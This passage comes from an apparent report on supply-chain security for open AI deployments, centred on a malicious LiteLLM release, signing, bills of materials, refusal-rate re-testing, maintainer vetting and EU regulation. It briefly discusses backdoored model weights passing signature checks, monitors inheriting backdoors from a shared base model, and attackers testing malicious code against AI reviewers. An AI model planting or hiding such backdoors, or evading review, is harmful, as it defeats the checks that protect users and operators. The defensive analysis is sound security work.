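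In November, LiteLLM adopted a signing method that gives each release a short-lived certificate tied to one workflow on the main branch of the release repository and records the signature in a public log. The October release would probably have received a valid signature under this method too. As LiteLLM's guide correctly states, checking a signature can show "who signed the image".

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and tells users to trust the old key only for images published before the malicious release. Software that checks the signature but not the date would still accept a saved copy of 1.107.0.

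An outsider could have learned more by rebuilding the package from the public source and comparing the result with the published package. In October the two would have differed because the malicious code came from another repository. The same comparison could have exposed the part of the xz backdoor that was in the release archive but not in the public source. This method requires a build that produces identical files every time, which is difficult for large packages with compiled code.

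Model signing applies the same idea to weights. A tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool in April 2025. Signing helps with first downloads, when a user would otherwise get both the model and its hash from the hub. An intruder who controls the hub but not the developer's signing identity can't sign altered weights as the developer, though the user still has to know whose signature to expect.

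Quantizing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer applies. If the person who quantized it signs the new files, that signature shows who made them but doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A model that already had a backdoor when its developer signed it will also pass a signature check.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials shortens the search for affected systems after a failure, but doesn't prevent the failure. When researchers broke PyTorch's restricted loading mode in April 2025, vLLM users needed to know which PyTorch version each server had. A company with a current bill of materials could have looked this up in minutes.

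Software bills of materials for AI also list models, datasets and their origins, and the SPDX 3.0 standard has a format for this. Filling it in is harder, because a list made from package metadata would miss code that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM, and most models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed.

Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them, and report that bills of materials for AI are not yet widely adopted. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent. When choosing a model, 48.8% of the publishers but only 25.0% of the users rated disclosure of the base model as critical, although users inherit the base model's flaws. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users replied. People who care about documentation were probably more likely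 to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

### Re-testing after a change

To catch silent errors, a company can keep a fixed set of prompts and rerun them whenever it changes the engine, the weights, the chat template or the gateway. Rounding can harmlessly change the wording of an answer, so the company should compare rates of refusal and correct answers rather than exact text.

Small changes require many prompts. If the refusal rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

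n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fall from 98% to 88% takes about 100 prompts to detect, while a fall from 98% to 96% takes about 1,140. Few small companies have that many harmful prompts suitable for testing. The developers of a popular engine could run this test once for everyone, at least on the most common models.

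The tests also have to resemble real use, including busy periods, because some faults appear only with certain batch sizes. Operators should also watch costs, because LiteLLM's caching bug in July 2026 left every answer correct but showed up in the bill.

Some checks take almost no effort. In February 2026, a LiteLLM change meant to fix a problem with OpenAI's client library made vLLM reject every embedding request (which turns text into numbers for searching) for about three hours. A single test request would have caught the fault. LiteLLM's guide now advises customers to try each new image in a test environment first. For an urgent security fix, a company could run the quick checks before deploying it and the full set afterwards.

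### Vetting a few maintainers or packages

One company can do little about a neglected, widely used package, but a registry could vet the most influential maintainers and packages. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated vetting maintainers for npm in 2018, when an average package relied on about 80 others from about 40 maintainers. They assumed that npm would vet the most influential maintainers first, and they excluded vetted maintainers from the count. Vetting about 140 maintainers, or 0.07% of the total, halved the average number of unvetted maintainers a package relied on. Vetting about 600 could bring that average below five.

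Vetting packages had a similar effect. Vetting the top 300 halved the average number of unvetted packages, vetting the top 1,500 cut it to a tenth, and the top 4,000 to a twenty-fifth.

Halving these averages would not necessarily halve the number of successful attacks. The simulation treats a vetted maintainer as completely safe, but the October attacker used the token of LiteLLM's GitHub owner, who would have passed any vetting. An identity check might have stopped "Jia Tan", unless the people behind the name had prepared for one. Attackers could also target maintainers just outside the vetted group.

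Reviewing code takes much more work than vetting people. One new release from each of the top 400 packages together contained more than 100,000 changed lines. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need over eight working weeks to read them, and many of the packages would have newer versions by then.

Machine learning's smaller core should make its maintainers easier to vet. A few frameworks, loaders and engines appear in most open deployments, and several have paid staff whom a registry could easily identify. Many of the small packages they depend on, such as MarkupSafe and six, would each take a reviewer days rather than months, and the reviews would also benefit other Python users.

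It is less clear how much effort is saved on code review. PyTorch and vLLM are large and change constantly, and PyTorch's packages include compiled code that nobody can read like source code. Nobody can review weights by reading them. AI reviewers reduce the work for defenders, but an attacker can test malicious code against the same reviewer before publishing it.

### Diversity or a well-defended centre

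Another defence, besides vetting the components that everyone shares, is for fewer people to share each one. In September 2003, after a series of worms had spread through Windows computers, *CyberInsecurity*, by Daniel Geer and six other security specialists, argued that one flaw in Microsoft's software could disable most of the world's computers at once. It suggested that no operating system should run more than half the machines in a critical industry. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals published the paper, but the argument can be judged separately from its publisher.

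Suppose every company uses the same inference engine, which has a 10% chance each year of a fault that harms all its users. If half the companies diversify by moving to a second engine with the same risk, and the two fail independently, the chance that everyone is harmed falls from 10% to 1%. But the chance that at least half are harmed rises from 10% to 19%, and the average share harmed stays at 10%.

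Diversity therefore makes the worst outcome rarer without reducing the average harm. It can even increase the average harm if two projects split the money and reviewers that one had before. If each engine's risk rises to 15%, the chance that everyone is harmed is still only 2.25%, but the average share harmed is 15%.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider answered the monoculture critics in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that diversity mainly helps against flaws in the software, while many attacks exploit bad configuration, which is easier to prevent on one standard system. They preferred a common system whose copies vary automatically, for example in how they arrange their memory, so that one attack doesn't work on all of them. This could help with memory errors in an engine such as llama.cpp, but it wouldn't stop a malicious pickle file or LiteLLM release, because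 neither depends on how memory is arranged.

The calculation also assumed that the engines fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a missile-defence problem, and each program was run on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, and as many as eight did in a few. Independent failures would have produced far fewer such cases. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

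Diversity still has some value despite their result. Les Hatton argued in 1997, using the same data, that a majority vote among three such programs would be much more reliable than a typical single one. But inference engines are probably less independent than the students' programs, because their developers copy code from one another. Wang and colleagues found that ten language models recommended the same risky package versions, so two teams that write their engines with AI may also get some of the same bugs.

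Whether to use one version of a component or several depends on the component. For a small package such as PyYAML, one version with reliable maintainers seems better than five neglected ones. A monitor should have a different base model from the chatbot it watches, mainly because both could inherit a backdoor from a shared one. A company can run one engine and keep another tested and ready. Running two gateways may be worse than running one if both hold the same keys, since a thief could steal them by breaking into either gateway.

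### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and the details within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

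These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which may help them connect incidents at several companies. The reporting duty doesn't cover silent errors. A tokenizer fault that made thousands of chatbots less safe would not be reportable unless it involved an exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident.

Most of the Act's other obligations begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will then have to check the outside components they use, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials. This list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a company could list PyTorch and leave out MarkupSafe.

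The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter obligations on open-source stewards. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes these as organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects without directly commercialising them. From December 2027, stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, but they don't face the Act's administrative fines. The foundation behind PyTorch looks like a steward. The company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise edition, so it is more likely to count as a manufacturer for that product.

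The September deadline gave open-source maintainers no new reporting duty. They may still get more requests for help from manufacturers that trace an exploited flaw to an open-source component, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 exempts individual contributors and projects that make no money, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). In September there was still no official scheme for attesting the security of open-source software. The Act also excludes web services, which probably leaves out many chatbots used only through a website.

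Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models, with exemptions for many open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

The AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity in systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on what information they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exemption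 protects volunteers, but it leaves the makers of many shared components with no duty under this rule to give their users information.

Governments have so far mostly offered advice on bills of materials for AI. In 2025 the G7's cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for them, with the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies leading the work. The vision encourages companies to record models and datasets alongside ordinary software, but does not legally require them to.

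### Adoption and funding

People adopt these defences most readily when the software applies them by default. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, and newer versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files automatically. Pinning is still optional, and many LiteLLM installations were unpinned in March 2026. If pip waited a short time by default before installing new releases, it would protect people who have never heard of lock files, provided that security fixes could bypass the wait.

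Somebody also has to look for bad releases during the wait. PyPI, which nearly every AI company uses, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and its security depends partly on a few voluntary payments. Alpha-Omega, a project funded by technology companies, pays the two security specialists who wrote PyPI's report on the March attacks. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew a proposal for a $1.5 million US government grant for security work because it could not accept the conditions on diversity programmes. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged the foundation $1.5 million over two years, with a focus on security.
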